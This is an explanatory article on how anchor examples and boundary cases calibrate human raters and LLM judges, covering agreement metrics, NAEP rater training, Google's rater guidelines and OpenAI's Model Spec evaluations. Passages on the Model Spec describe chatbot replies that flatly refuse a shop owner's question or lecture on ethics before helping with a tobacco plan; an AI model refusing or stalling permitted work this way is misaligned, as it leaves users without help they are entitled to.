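# Worked examples and anchor cases for calibrating human and AI graders

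## What a score means and how an example fixes it

In grading, a worked example is a piece of work that already has an agreed score. Graders study these examples to learn what each score on a scale means, and exam boards have long used them to train markers. AI developers have the same need, because people and language models now grade chatbot replies in large numbers. A grader is any person or model that assigns a score or verdict to an output, and a human grader is also called a rater. Graders apply a rubric, which is a set of written criteria and score descriptions. Rubric wording can be ambiguous. For example, "minor potential for harm" can cover quite different replies depending on who reads it. An example with a score attached removes some of this ambiguity, and how much it removes depends on why graders differ.

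### One reply, two scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day for back pain. The chatbot correctly gives the standard maximum but does not mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, or that someone with liver disease should ask a doctor first. Two raters, Ruth and Omar, read the same rubric and grade the reply for harmlessness from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (no potential for harm). Ruth gives it a 2 and Omar a 4.

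Perhaps both graders think the missing warning could hurt someone and differ only on how many points to deduct for it. In that case it would help a lot to give them an example, such as a reply about ibuprofen that gives the right dose, leaves out the warning about stomach ulcers, and has an agreed score of 3. Each grader could then judge whether the paracetamol reply is better or worse than that one, and their scores would probably end up close together.

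But perhaps Omar doesn't count omissions as harm at all. Everything the chatbot wrote was true, and he took a point off only because the reply was curt. From the ibuprofen example he can see that somebody marked a similar reply down, but not why, and he may well assume it was for tone. Even if he guesses the reason, he is following a ruling he disagrees with. Somebody had to decide that omissions count before anyone could score the example, and adding more examples can't replace that decision.

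This decision has large consequences. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible medical actions on a nine-point scale. A 9 marks an action that could do severe harm if the doctor leaves it out, and a 1 marks an action that could do severe harm if the doctor takes it. The instructions limited harm to medical harm to the patient, so the cost of a wasteful test did not count. When the team then scored the advice of AI systems, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omar's rule would have hidden most of them. With these instructions, the three physicians who rated each action came within two points of one another 95.5% of the time on actions that were clearly right or wrong, though most of the physicians were specialists in the field, which must have helped.

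Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreement over safety labels into three sources: raters who misunderstand the task, policies that leave a question open, and raters who hold different values. They found signs of all three in a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each labeled by 123 people. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Some thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not address. And when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. A good example can correct a misunderstanding or settle a question the policy left open, but in the tea case it can only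 show raters whose view prevails. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the last two sources are hard to separate, since clarifying a vague policy often means making a choice about values.

Something very like Ruth's 2 and Omar's 4 turns up in real data. For Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, four evaluators with lived experience of disability rated 175 chatbot prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their median ratings ran from 2 to 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. That looks like a difference over where the lines lie. The evaluators also judged the chatbots' replies, in pairs, as simply harmful or safe, and there they split on 27.2% of the 525 replies. They agreed best on physical harm and stereotyping and worst on pity, where the disabled community itself is divided over what is offensive. (A yes-or-no label has a line in it too, so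 some of that split may again be about strictness.)

Evidence suggests that strictness is sometimes only a small part of the problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments of whether chatbot replies met particular medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but their general leniency as individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. That figure may not carry over to Ruth and Omar, because a met-or-not-met label on a narrow criterion leaves less room for strictness than a five-point scale does. Missing information did matter. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, against 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference (13.4%). An example can't supply a missing fact, such as whether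 the person with back pain has a liver condition, but the writer of the test question can.

### Anchors, boundary cases and reference answers

The ibuprofen reply is an anchor, which is an output with an agreed score, in this case 3, used to show graders what that score means or to check their grading. Scoring programmes do both. In the American school tests that *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) examines, raters learned the rubric, then studied anchor responses for every score point. Later, they graded other responses that experts had already scored, which were hidden among their ordinary work.

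An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. If a developer pastes the ibuprofen reply and its score into the judge's prompt, the anchor becomes a demonstration. A prompt with a few demonstrations is called "few-shot", and one with none is called "zero-shot".

A boundary case is an output that lies close to the line between two adjacent scores or verdicts. For example, a paracetamol reply that gives the dose and adds "check with a pharmacist if you take anything else" might be a 3 or a 4. Once a panel agrees on 4, the reply can serve as a more informative anchor than a flawless 5, because it shows roughly where 4 begins. Graders tend to disagree on boundary cases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that raters of model replies disagreed most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and hardly ever between the two ends of the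 scale. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on those in the middle. Part of that pattern follows from their method, since they measured the quality of a reply by the same votes, so a split vote put it in the middle.

A reference answer is a model solution to the item being graded, such as a pharmacist's own answer to the paracetamol question. People often confuse it with an anchor, but it has no score. It shows Ruth and Omar that a good reply mentions cold remedies, but they still have to work out how many points to take off if a reply doesn't. That hardly matters when the verdict is only right or wrong. The annotators for *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, saw the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and only had to say whether the system was correct. On a five-point scale,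 most of the difficulty is getting from knowing what a good answer looks like to knowing what a 3 looks like.

Anchors usually come in sets. The coverage of a set is the range of score levels, topics and kinds of output that it represents, and the label balance of a group of demonstrations is the share that each score or verdict has among them. Calibration means bringing a grader's scores into line with an agreed standard. (Forecasters use the same word for matching stated probabilities to actual frequencies, which is another matter.)

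### Graders in AI training

Graders help train AI systems as well as test them. Developers often train chatbots by first having raters compare two replies and say which is better. They use many of these preference labels to train a reward model, which scores any reply by predicting how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. LLM judges can replace the raters, supply the reward themselves, or score the finished chatbot. Oesterling and colleagues point out that developers use both human and LLM labels for the training data, the reward and the evaluation, so a misplaced boundary between scores in a rubric can affect all three.

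Whether Ruth's strictness affects the model depends on how developers use her scores. If she only picks the safer of two replies, her strictness cancels out because she is equally strict with both. But if a developer discards every reply she scores below 3, her strictness determines which replies the model learns from.

### Severity, ranking and how to measure them

That difference needs names. Severity is a grader's tendency to score lower than the standard across the board, and leniency is the opposite. Rank-order agreement is the extent to which two graders put the same outputs in the same order of quality. A grader can do well on one and badly on the other. Here are five more replies, with the scores an expert panel has agreed on and the scores from Ruth and Omar:

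| Reply | Agreed score | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Ruth scores every reply exactly one point too low. Omar scores three of the five correctly but gives a 4 to the most harmful one.

**Mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average distance between the grader's score and the agreed one, ignoring direction. Ruth's is 1 and Omar's is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Signed bias is the same average with the direction of each error kept. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it alongside MAE for LLM judges. Omar's bias is +0.2. Ruth's is −1, the same size as her MAE, which means all her errors run in the same direction.

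**Spearman rank correlation** replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (order reversed). Ruth gets a perfect 1, and Omar gets about 0.30. *MAASAI* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to grade answers about astronomical data, warns that scores can all be one point too low and still give a perfect ranking, as Ruth's do. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns of Omar's pattern, in which a judge has a low MAE but still can't tell good work from poor.

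**Cohen's kappa** measures how often two graders give the same score, corrected for chance. If *p* is the share of outputs on which they match, and *e* is the share on which they would match by chance given how often each uses each score, then kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the rest. If two judges each flag 5 replies in 100 as unsafe, and never the same ones, they agree on 90 replies. Chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is just below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found safety judges with high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero.

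Plain kappa counts every miss equally, whatever its size. **Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) weights each miss by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. It equals 1 minus the average squared miss divided by the average squared miss expected by chance. Ruth and Omar both have an average squared miss of 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of a grader's scores with every agreed score. For Ruth it is 3.08, which gives her a QWK of 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68. Omar's scores bunch around 3 and 4, which lowers his chance figure to 1.32 and his QWK to 0.24.

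| Measure | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Signed bias | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Omar is the better grader by MAE and plain kappa, and Ruth is better by Spearman and QWK. QWK is the most common measure in studies of LLM essay scoring, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) gives its usual thresholds as 0.70 for acceptable and 0.80 for strong. Ruth nearly reaches the acceptable threshold without having given a single correct score. QWK doesn't distinguish her kind of error from Omar's, and the two need different corrections. Ruth can look at one anchor with an agreed 3, notice that she would have given it a 2, and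 add a point to all her scores. Omar has to find out what he missed in reply A.

Psychometricians, who study measurement in testing, have a model that pulls the pieces apart. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and LLM raters of summaries. For any two neighbouring scores, it sets the log of the odds of the higher score over the lower one as follows:

log-odds = quality of the output − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two scores

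The second term is Ruth's strictness, which lowers her odds of giving the higher score by the same amount at every step of the scale. The thresholds are the lines that a rubric and its anchors are supposed to fix. The model has no term for Omar's belief that silence can't be harmful, so that belief would show up as scores the model fails to predict.

LLM judges can differ widely in severity even when their scores correlate about equally well with human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, which gives little basis for choosing one judge over another. But the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and the human scores came from practice-essay websites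 that don't document their raters. This makes it hard to say which judge was right, but the spread between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

### The scale itself

Even the choice of numerical scale matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, sentence similarity and open-ended chat. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so scores from 0 to 5 could be as fine-grained as scores from 0 to 100. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. Unlike Spearman correlation, it drops when one side is consistently harsher.

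Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The small lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 disappeared at some settings when the team re-ran two of the models with different amounts of randomness in their output. The best scale also depended on the task, with 0 to 100 doing best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, the set of open-ended chat questions. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and did not include the 1-to-5 scale that Ruth and Omar use.

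The models' own scores were not always consistent across scales either. After rescaling, the average agreement between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. A developer who moves from a five-point to a ten-point scale therefore probably shouldn't just double the scores on the old anchors, at least for open-ended replies. Omar's pattern also appeared in the larger set of MT-Bench scores. On the 0-to-5 scale, MT-Bench had the smallest average error of the six benchmarks, 8.5% of the range, but also the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.517.

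## Anchor sets and boundary cases in rater training and guidelines

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of students in mathematics, reading and other subjects. Computers score the multiple-choice questions and people score the written answers, according to *Score the Assessment* by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency in charge of NAEP. In 2022, 128 raters spent about five weeks scoring the mathematics tests. NCES has described how it trains its raters in a series of pages dated between 2005 and 2022, and almost every step uses anchors.

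### How NAEP trains its raters

Training starts from the rubric, which NAEP calls a scoring guide. Nearly every question has its own guide with two to five score levels, but writing uses one general six-point guide. The people who write a question also draft its guide, so the first draft is partly a guess about what students will say. NCES then tries the question out on about 500 students. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, a standing committee of educators, subject specialists and curriculum experts compares the guide with some of their answers to check whether it separates the levels in the right places. The guide can still be changed at this stage if it doesn't cover an answer. The committee also oversees the choice of example papers.

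Staff have 200 sample responses to choose from for each question, according to NCES's account of how it plans scoring. The practice and qualifying sets described below usually use 30 to 48 of these, in addition to those used as anchors.

Raters work in teams of 10 to 12, with a trainer and a supervisor. A team learns one question and scores every response to it before moving on to the next. According to NCES's *Training Packets*, the trainer reads the question aloud, then the description of each score level, and then takes the team through the anchor papers. NCES also describes notes on the training papers that explain their scores.

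Raters then score one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers on their own. According to NCES's *Practice Sets*, each set covers the whole range of scores, in random order, and includes the kinds of answer that students commonly give. It also has stronger and weaker papers within a single score, such as a "high 2" and a "low 2", and some papers on the border between two scores. The harder papers tend to come in the second set.

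Even simple questions need papers like these. In a rubric from *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a handbook from the American testing organisation ETS, a social studies answer gets 2 points if it accurately presents two pieces of evidence, 1 point for one piece and 0 for none. Suppose a student gives one good piece of evidence and then repeats it in different words. That answer should get 1 point, but a rater in a hurry might give it 2. Suppose another student gives one good piece and a second that names the right event but the wrong year. The rubric doesn't say whether a wrong year makes the evidence inaccurate, so the answer could get 1 or 2 points. Once the experts have agreed on a score for that paper, the whole team knows how to treat a wrong date.

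After each practice set, the trainer counts how many raters gave each paper a 1, a 2, and so on. The trainer may ask someone to explain their score, then gives the correct score and discusses it. This could help with Omar, who doesn't count omissions as harm. Anchors alone might not change his mind, but if he has to explain his 4 to the team, the trainer will hear why he gave it and can tell him that omissions count. Trainers and supervisors keep notes on all such decisions, partly on wall charts, and supervisors make sure raters write them down too.

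For longer questions and the trickier short ones, raters then have to pass a test on two more sets of 10 to 12 papers, measured by exact agreement with the scores already assigned. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* gives the pass marks as 90% for two-point questions, 80% for three-point questions and 70% for questions with four to six points. A higher pass mark makes sense when there are fewer scores to choose from, since a rater who guesses will match more often. A rater who fails may get more training, score on probation, or have to leave the team for that question.

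Both raters from the paracetamol example would fail. Omar matched 60% of the agreed scores and Ruth matched none, so her result looks far worse, although she would probably need only a short talk with the trainer.

A 20-paper qualifying test will pass some weak raters and fail some good ones by chance. Suppose a rater has to match the correct score on at least 14 papers, and has the same chance of matching each one. A rater who normally matches 60% of scores will pass about a quarter of the time, and one who normally matches 80% will fail about 9% of the time. ETS recommends that testing programmes estimate how often their qualifying tests classify raters correctly, and whether a rater would get the same result on a second test.

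Candidates can also pass a qualifying test from memory. Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*, an audit of Florida's school writing test, raised this concern about candidates who repeat the training and may see the same papers again. They may remember the correct scores, especially as the training explains some of them. Florida had replaced some essays and reordered the rest, but the auditors thought a rater might still remember an individual essay.

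Other programmes use much the same sequence. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education also has raters answer each test question themselves before they see any student's work. The department gives them two chances to pass the qualifying set.

### How experts agree on the anchors' scores

If the scores on the training papers are wrong, all 128 people trained this way will learn the same mistake. At NAEP, content and scoring experts score the qualifying papers in advance, and the standing committee reviews the training sets before scoring starts. ETS asks programmes to use a panel of several experts, who can be test developers or senior raters with a good record, and to document who they were and what qualified them.

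ETS also wants the panel to genuinely agree on each score, and warns that an exemplar, its word for an anchor, can cause errors later if it has no clear and definitive score. Experts find borderline papers the hardest to agree on. But if the panel drops every paper that divides it, the remaining anchors will be obvious 1s and obvious 2s, and raters will still have to guess where one score ends and the other begins. Averaging doesn't help either, because if two experts give the wrong-date paper a 1 and two give it a 2, the average is 1.5, which raters can't award. The panel has to discuss the paper until it agrees on a rule about wrong dates, and the rule is worth writing next to the score.

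NAEP seems to use borderline papers more to train raters than to test them. NCES lists these papers as part of the practice sets but not the qualifying sets, though some qualifying sets include high and low examples of the same score. This seems fair, since raters shouldn't be disqualified over papers that the experts themselves had to argue about.

ETS also recommends choosing exemplars that cover the whole scale and include several kinds of response at every score level. Written responses should differ in length, vocabulary and grammar, and spoken ones in accent, tone and speed. Where possible, the exemplars should also reflect the test takers' range of native languages and cultural backgrounds. ETS doesn't spell out what goes wrong without this variety, but if every essay with a top score is long and every essay with a bottom score is short, raters may start scoring essays by their length.

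Raters also need examples of atypical responses, such as answers that are off-topic or impossible to score. ETS wants raters to learn how to score these responses or when to pass them to someone more expert. With a chatbot, an atypical response might be a reply in the wrong language or one that breaks off mid-sentence. A rater who has only seen complete replies in English may not know whether to give such a reply a 1 or report a fault.

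NAEP rarely changes its scoring guides and training papers after the first full use of a question, so that it can compare students across years. If students start giving a new kind of answer, staff add notes on how they applied the guide to it. They also re-check raters with pre-scored papers during scoring.

### Guidelines with a new question every time

A NAEP team has one question and a huge pile of answers to it, so its anchors are always answers to the question at hand. Raters of chatbots and search engines are usually in a different position. The next item may be about paracetamol, and the one after that about a tobacco business. No programme can prepare anchors for every question that users might ask, so the examples in these guidelines have to illustrate a principle with one request and leave the grader to apply it to another. (NAEP's writing test is a little closer to this, with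 a single guide for all its tasks.)

Human raters use Google's guidelines to judge web pages and search results, and Google uses the ratings to check how well its ranking systems work. The ratings don't directly affect where a page ranks (Google, 2023). Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) has a section near the start, headed "Raters Must Represent the User", that settles whose judgment counts. Someone has to make that kind of decision before an example can have a score.

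Unlike NAEP, which keeps its examples fixed, Google regularly updates its own. In November 2023 it removed outdated and redundant examples, added newer ones, including short videos, and simplified its "Needs Met" scale, which measures how well a result gives searchers what they want. In January 2025 the guidelines grew from 170 to 181 pages, partly through new examples in the sections on the "Lowest" and "Low" ratings for page quality, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). Examples of these two adjacent ratings should help raters tell them apart. The same update added examples of searches with less common meanings, where it isn't obvious how much credit a result deserves.

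AI-generated pages now fall under these guidelines too. TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a blog post for people trying to improve their search rankings, says that AI-generated content with no added value gets the Lowest rating. It describes the September 2025 edition as still current in April 2026. Google's approach suits a web that keeps changing, but if the average rating goes up after a revision, Google has to work out whether the results got better or the new examples made raters more lenient.

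### The examples in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, not a training manual for raters. It first appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is mainly for people, including OpenAI's staff, users and policymakers, but its examples are also meant to help models apply it in grey areas.

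Most of the examples pair a short request with two replies, one marked as compliant and the other as a violation. The replies aren't scored on a scale, and the violation may come with a short reason. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply helps with the plan and mentions that the industry is heavily regulated. The other insists on dealing with the ethical concerns first, and is marked as a violation for that reason. Since both replies engage with the request, a reader can see fairly precisely what the second one did wrong.

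OpenAI says it keeps the number of examples small, picks the most informative, and often uses hard requests near an important decision boundary. But *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long review of an earlier version, says the biggest general flaw is that many examples come from the "most convenient world", where there are several good reasons for the right answer and hardly any against it. The tobacco example arguably fits, since selling tobacco is legal and the user asks for ordinary business advice.

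The compliant replies also show the tone and style that OpenAI wants. That is sensible in a document about how a model should behave, but it could mislead a grader. If the compliant replies are all brisk and neatly organised, a grader who learns from them might mark down a rambling reply that breaks no rule. ETS advises showing graders different styles at each score, which is hard to do in a document whose examples all model one good style.

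### The shop owner's question

In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the announcement of the 2024 version, a user says they run a small shop and asks which popular shoplifting methods they should look out for. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here, because an answer would help a shop owner, but a thief could pretend to own a shop and use the same information. The ideal reply lists some common methods, and the non-ideal reply flatly refuses.

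A rater can learn from this example that refusing is not automatically the safe choice, and that possible misuse isn't always enough reason to withhold an answer. If the rater's job is to pick the better of two replies, and the next pair is similar to this one, they need only the label.

The example is less useful to a rater who has to give scores from 1 to 5. "Non-ideal" only means that the refusal falls short of the best reply, so it could be a 1 or a 3. The two replies are also so far apart that many kinds of reply could fall between them, such as a list with a lecture attached or a list that leaves out half the methods.

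The label also doesn't show which detail made the list acceptable. It could have been the user's claim to own a shop, though a chatbot can't check that, or that the methods are common knowledge, or that shoplifting does limited damage. All three explanations fit the label, but they lead to different scores on other requests. If a novelist asks the same question for a crime story, a rater who thinks the shop made the difference may want a refusal, while one who thinks common knowledge did will want an answer. If a bank clerk asks about popular methods of fraud, a rater who relied on the limited damage may hesitate, even though the clerk's reason for asking is as good as the shop owner's.

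A panel could narrow this down by scoring several replies to the same question and writing down its reasons, as NAEP does. Here is an invented set, with one score for overall quality:

| Reply to the shop owner | Agreed score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1 | The owner gets no help with an ordinary problem |
| Lists common methods, then explains step by step how to defeat a security tag | 2 | The steps help a thief much more than a shop owner |
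| Says only that thieves hide things in bags | 3 | Harmless and true, but too thin to be much use |
| Lists common methods briefly, with no advice on spotting them | 4 | Answers the question, but the owner has to work out what to do |
| Lists common methods and what staff can watch for | 5 | Useful to the owner, with little extra for a thief |

The reasons matter most for the two lowest scores. A rater who saw only the scores, without the reasons, might conclude that both replies had the same fault, when the 1 gives too little detail and the 2 gives too much. The 4 and the 5 would help with close calls near the top of the scale, and the 2 shows roughly where detail becomes a problem. But these anchors still don't cover the novelist. To cover that case, the panel would need to pair the same reply with a different request and see whether its score changes.

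The panel also had to decide that a refusal is worse than the steps for defeating a tag. Another panel could reasonably reverse that ranking.

### Examples for a model grader

OpenAI also gives the Model Spec to an LLM judge. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a 596-prompt test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation including the model's reply, and a short rubric written for that prompt.

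In one prompt, a developer has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a reply of one haiku complies. The rubric states the deciding point, that the developer's instruction overrides the user's request, but includes no sample reply. Writing a rubric for a single prompt is close to NAEP's practice of writing a separate guide for each question. Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made the judge's grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough. They don't report the size of the improvement.

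The judge scores each reply from 1 to 7 five times, explaining its score each time, and the median is used. A 6 or 7 counts as a pass and anything lower as a fail, so the most important boundary is between 5 and 6. The Spec's examples can show the judge that a reply is compliant or a violation, but none of the materials that Guo and Wolfe list shows it what a 5 or a 6 looks like. This hardly matters for the haiku, where the rubric allows only one right answer, but it could matter for a tobacco business plan that includes a single sentence about lung cancer.

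A human rater who was unsure about that sentence could ask the trainer, but the judge has to pick a number. Taking the median of five scores smooths out random variation, but if the judge is too strict about such sentences all five times, the median will be too strict as well.

Guo and Wolfe have a check somewhat like a qualifying set. For each prompt, the team wrote hypothetical replies, and people labelled them as compliant or not. The team then graded the replies with the rubric and compared the verdicts with the human labels. Where they differed, reviewers looked for the mistake in the rubric, the judge's reading of it, and the human label. This makes the check broader than NAEP's qualifying test, which counts any difference from the agreed scores as the rater's mistake.

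Guo and Wolfe don't say how many of the replies in the check were close calls. If most were clear passes or clear failures, the judge could match every human label and still put the line between 5 and 6 in the wrong place. A misplaced line would probably affect the pass rates, such as 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 72% for GPT-4o, more than the order of the models. Guo and Wolfe also advise readers to compare models and not to take the absolute rates too seriously, but their reason is that they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests come up in real use.

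## How human scores change when the anchors change

NAEP's policy of rarely changing its training papers makes sense only if new anchors could change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. That seems plausible, because a phrase like "well organised" can describe a good essay by an eight-year-old or by a teenager, and raters have to work out from the examples which standard applies. Researchers can test this by changing the anchors, keeping the rubric and essays the same, and checking whether the scores change.

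### The same essays with different anchors

*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), published in *Applied Measurement in Education*, describes a test in which two groups of raters scored the same student writing with the same rubric. One group used anchors from a single grade, and the other used anchors from three grades. The groups differed in how high they scored the writing and in how they ranked it.

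*Operationalizing the Rubric*, a conference paper by Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003), used the same design six years earlier. It covered writing by 317 students in grade 3, 180 in grade 5 and 172 in grade 8 (aged about 8, 10 and 13). Twelve raters from a commercial testing company scored with across-grade anchors, and six or seven raters scored each set of papers with within-grade anchors. Popp and colleagues concluded that the quality raters see in a piece of writing depends on the anchors, which they call the "operational definition" of the rubric. The two papers may share data, so it's safer to count them as one finding.

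The 2009 study's weak point is that different people used the different anchors. If one group happened to be half a point harsher, its scores would look just like those of a group whose anchors set a standard half a point higher. The study used Rasch models, the same family as the log-odds model for summaries described earlier, but these models alone can't separate the graders' severity from the anchors' effect. If you add half a point to the severity of everyone in one group and subtract half a point from the effect of their anchors, the model predicts the same scores. The 2009 paper assumes that the anchors caused the difference.

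With so few raters, chance could matter a lot. Suppose raters with identical anchors differ in severity with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The gap between the average of 12 raters and the average of 6 others then has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(1/12 + 1/6) = 0.2 points. A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points would not be unusual, even if the anchors had no effect.

The change in order is harder to explain by rater severity, because a group that is equally harsh with everyone doesn't change the order. But if a different small group scored each grade level, a lenient group for grade 3 and a harsh one for grade 8 could still move some younger students above older ones. Researchers could check for this by having all the raters score some of the same papers before they see any anchors.

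Linn, Kiplinger and Chapman (1992) report on a four-day workshop where raters from three other states scored each state's papers, using their own states' usual procedures. The correlations between states were generally high, so they ranked the papers similarly, but some states gave much higher scores than others to the same papers. This is like Ruth's strictness in the paracetamol example, except that a whole state shares it. The states' procedures may have differed in more than their anchors, so this is weaker evidence about anchors in particular.

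In *Anchor paper selection procedures and their impact on direct writing assessment*, Matthews (2000), who wrote most of the technical manual for Tennessee's writing assessment programme, examined the state's tests from 1993 to 1998. The anchor papers did not represent the whole student population, and the regions that supplied the most anchors also had higher average scores. Raters may have come to see those regions' style of writing as the good style, or students there may simply have written better, leading staff to choose more of their papers as anchors. The correlation can't show which explanation is right.

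### Judging against what one has seen

If anchors do shift scores, one possible reason is that people judge things by comparison with what they have recently seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci gave this idea a precise form in his range-frequency theory. According to the theory, people combine two comparisons. They consider where an item falls between the worst and the best they have seen, and they consider how many of the other items it beats. If both comparisons count equally, the formula is:

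judgment = ½ × (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + ½ × share of the other items that are worse

Here is an invented example. Suppose that we could measure the true quality of an essay from 0 to 100, and that raters see one of these sets of five anchors:

- **Grade 3 anchors:** 10, 20, 30, 45 and 50
- **Grade 8 anchors:** 50, 65, 70, 80 and 90
- **Mixed anchors:** 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90

A third grader writes an essay with a quality of 40. Among the grade 3 anchors, it is 0.75 of the way from the lowest to the highest and better than three of the five, so the judgment is the average of 0.75 and 0.6, or 0.675. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is a score of 3.70. Among the mixed anchors, the same essay is 0.375 of the way up and better than two of the five, which gives it a score of 2.55. The table also includes an eighth grader's essay with a quality of 60.

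| Essay | Score with own-grade anchors | Score with mixed anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Third grader, quality 40 | 3.70 | 2.55 |
| Eighth grader, quality 60 | 1.90 | 3.45 |

The third grader scores well above the eighth grader with own-grade anchors and well below with mixed anchors. Range-frequency theory can therefore account for both of the differences in the 2009 study, provided that the change in order was between students in different grades. It can't account for a reversal between two third graders, because under the theory the better of two essays judged against the same anchors never gets the lower score. Such a reversal might happen if the top papers in one anchor set were full of vivid detail and those in the other were plain but well organised, so that the two groups of raters learned to value different things.

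A simpler account is that raters just do as the trainer asks and look for the closest anchor. If the grade 3 anchors have agreed scores from 1 to 5, the third grader's essay is closest to the anchor scored 4. Among the mixed anchors, it falls halfway between the 2 and the 3. These scores are close to the ones in the table, so it is hard to tell the two accounts apart in a study that only swaps the anchors.

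An experiment could separate these two explanations by keeping the scored anchors the same and changing some of the unscored essays that raters read beforehand. Under range-frequency theory, a batch of brilliant essays would lower the scores that follow, while raters who only match essays to anchors should be unaffected. Raters keep reading essays after training ends, so if the theory is right, each new essay can change their sense of the range, however well the anchors were chosen.

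Contrast is a related effect, caused by the most recent example. If Ruth has just read a chatbot reply that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, one that only leaves out a warning may look fairly safe, and she might give it a 3 where she would normally give a 2. If she has just read a perfect reply, she might give the same reply a 1. A shift in range would affect everyone who studied the same set, but contrast depends on what each rater read last. Two raters with the same anchors could therefore disagree because they read the replies in a different order.

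### Teaching raters a shared standard

A third explanation is that anchors give raters a shared idea of good work. Psychologists who study job appraisals have tested this explanation the most. Managers often have their own ideas of what makes a good worker, so one may praise behaviour that another marks down. In 1981, John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as a remedy.

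Cotten (2004), in *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, describes the training procedure. Trainees study the job description and discuss what the job requires. They then rate some practice cases and write down their reasons. The trainer tells them the experts' ratings and reasons, and the group discusses where its own ratings differ. NAEP's practice sets work in much the same way, except that raters score test papers instead of employees.

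Frame-of-reference training generally makes ratings more accurate, which in most of this research means closer to the ratings of experts. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, compared it with three other kinds of rater training. *Rater training revisited* (2012), by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

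But Roch and colleagues found that some kinds of accuracy improved more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores on each aspect of the job. Since a correlation isn't affected by severity, Ruth would get a perfect result before any training.

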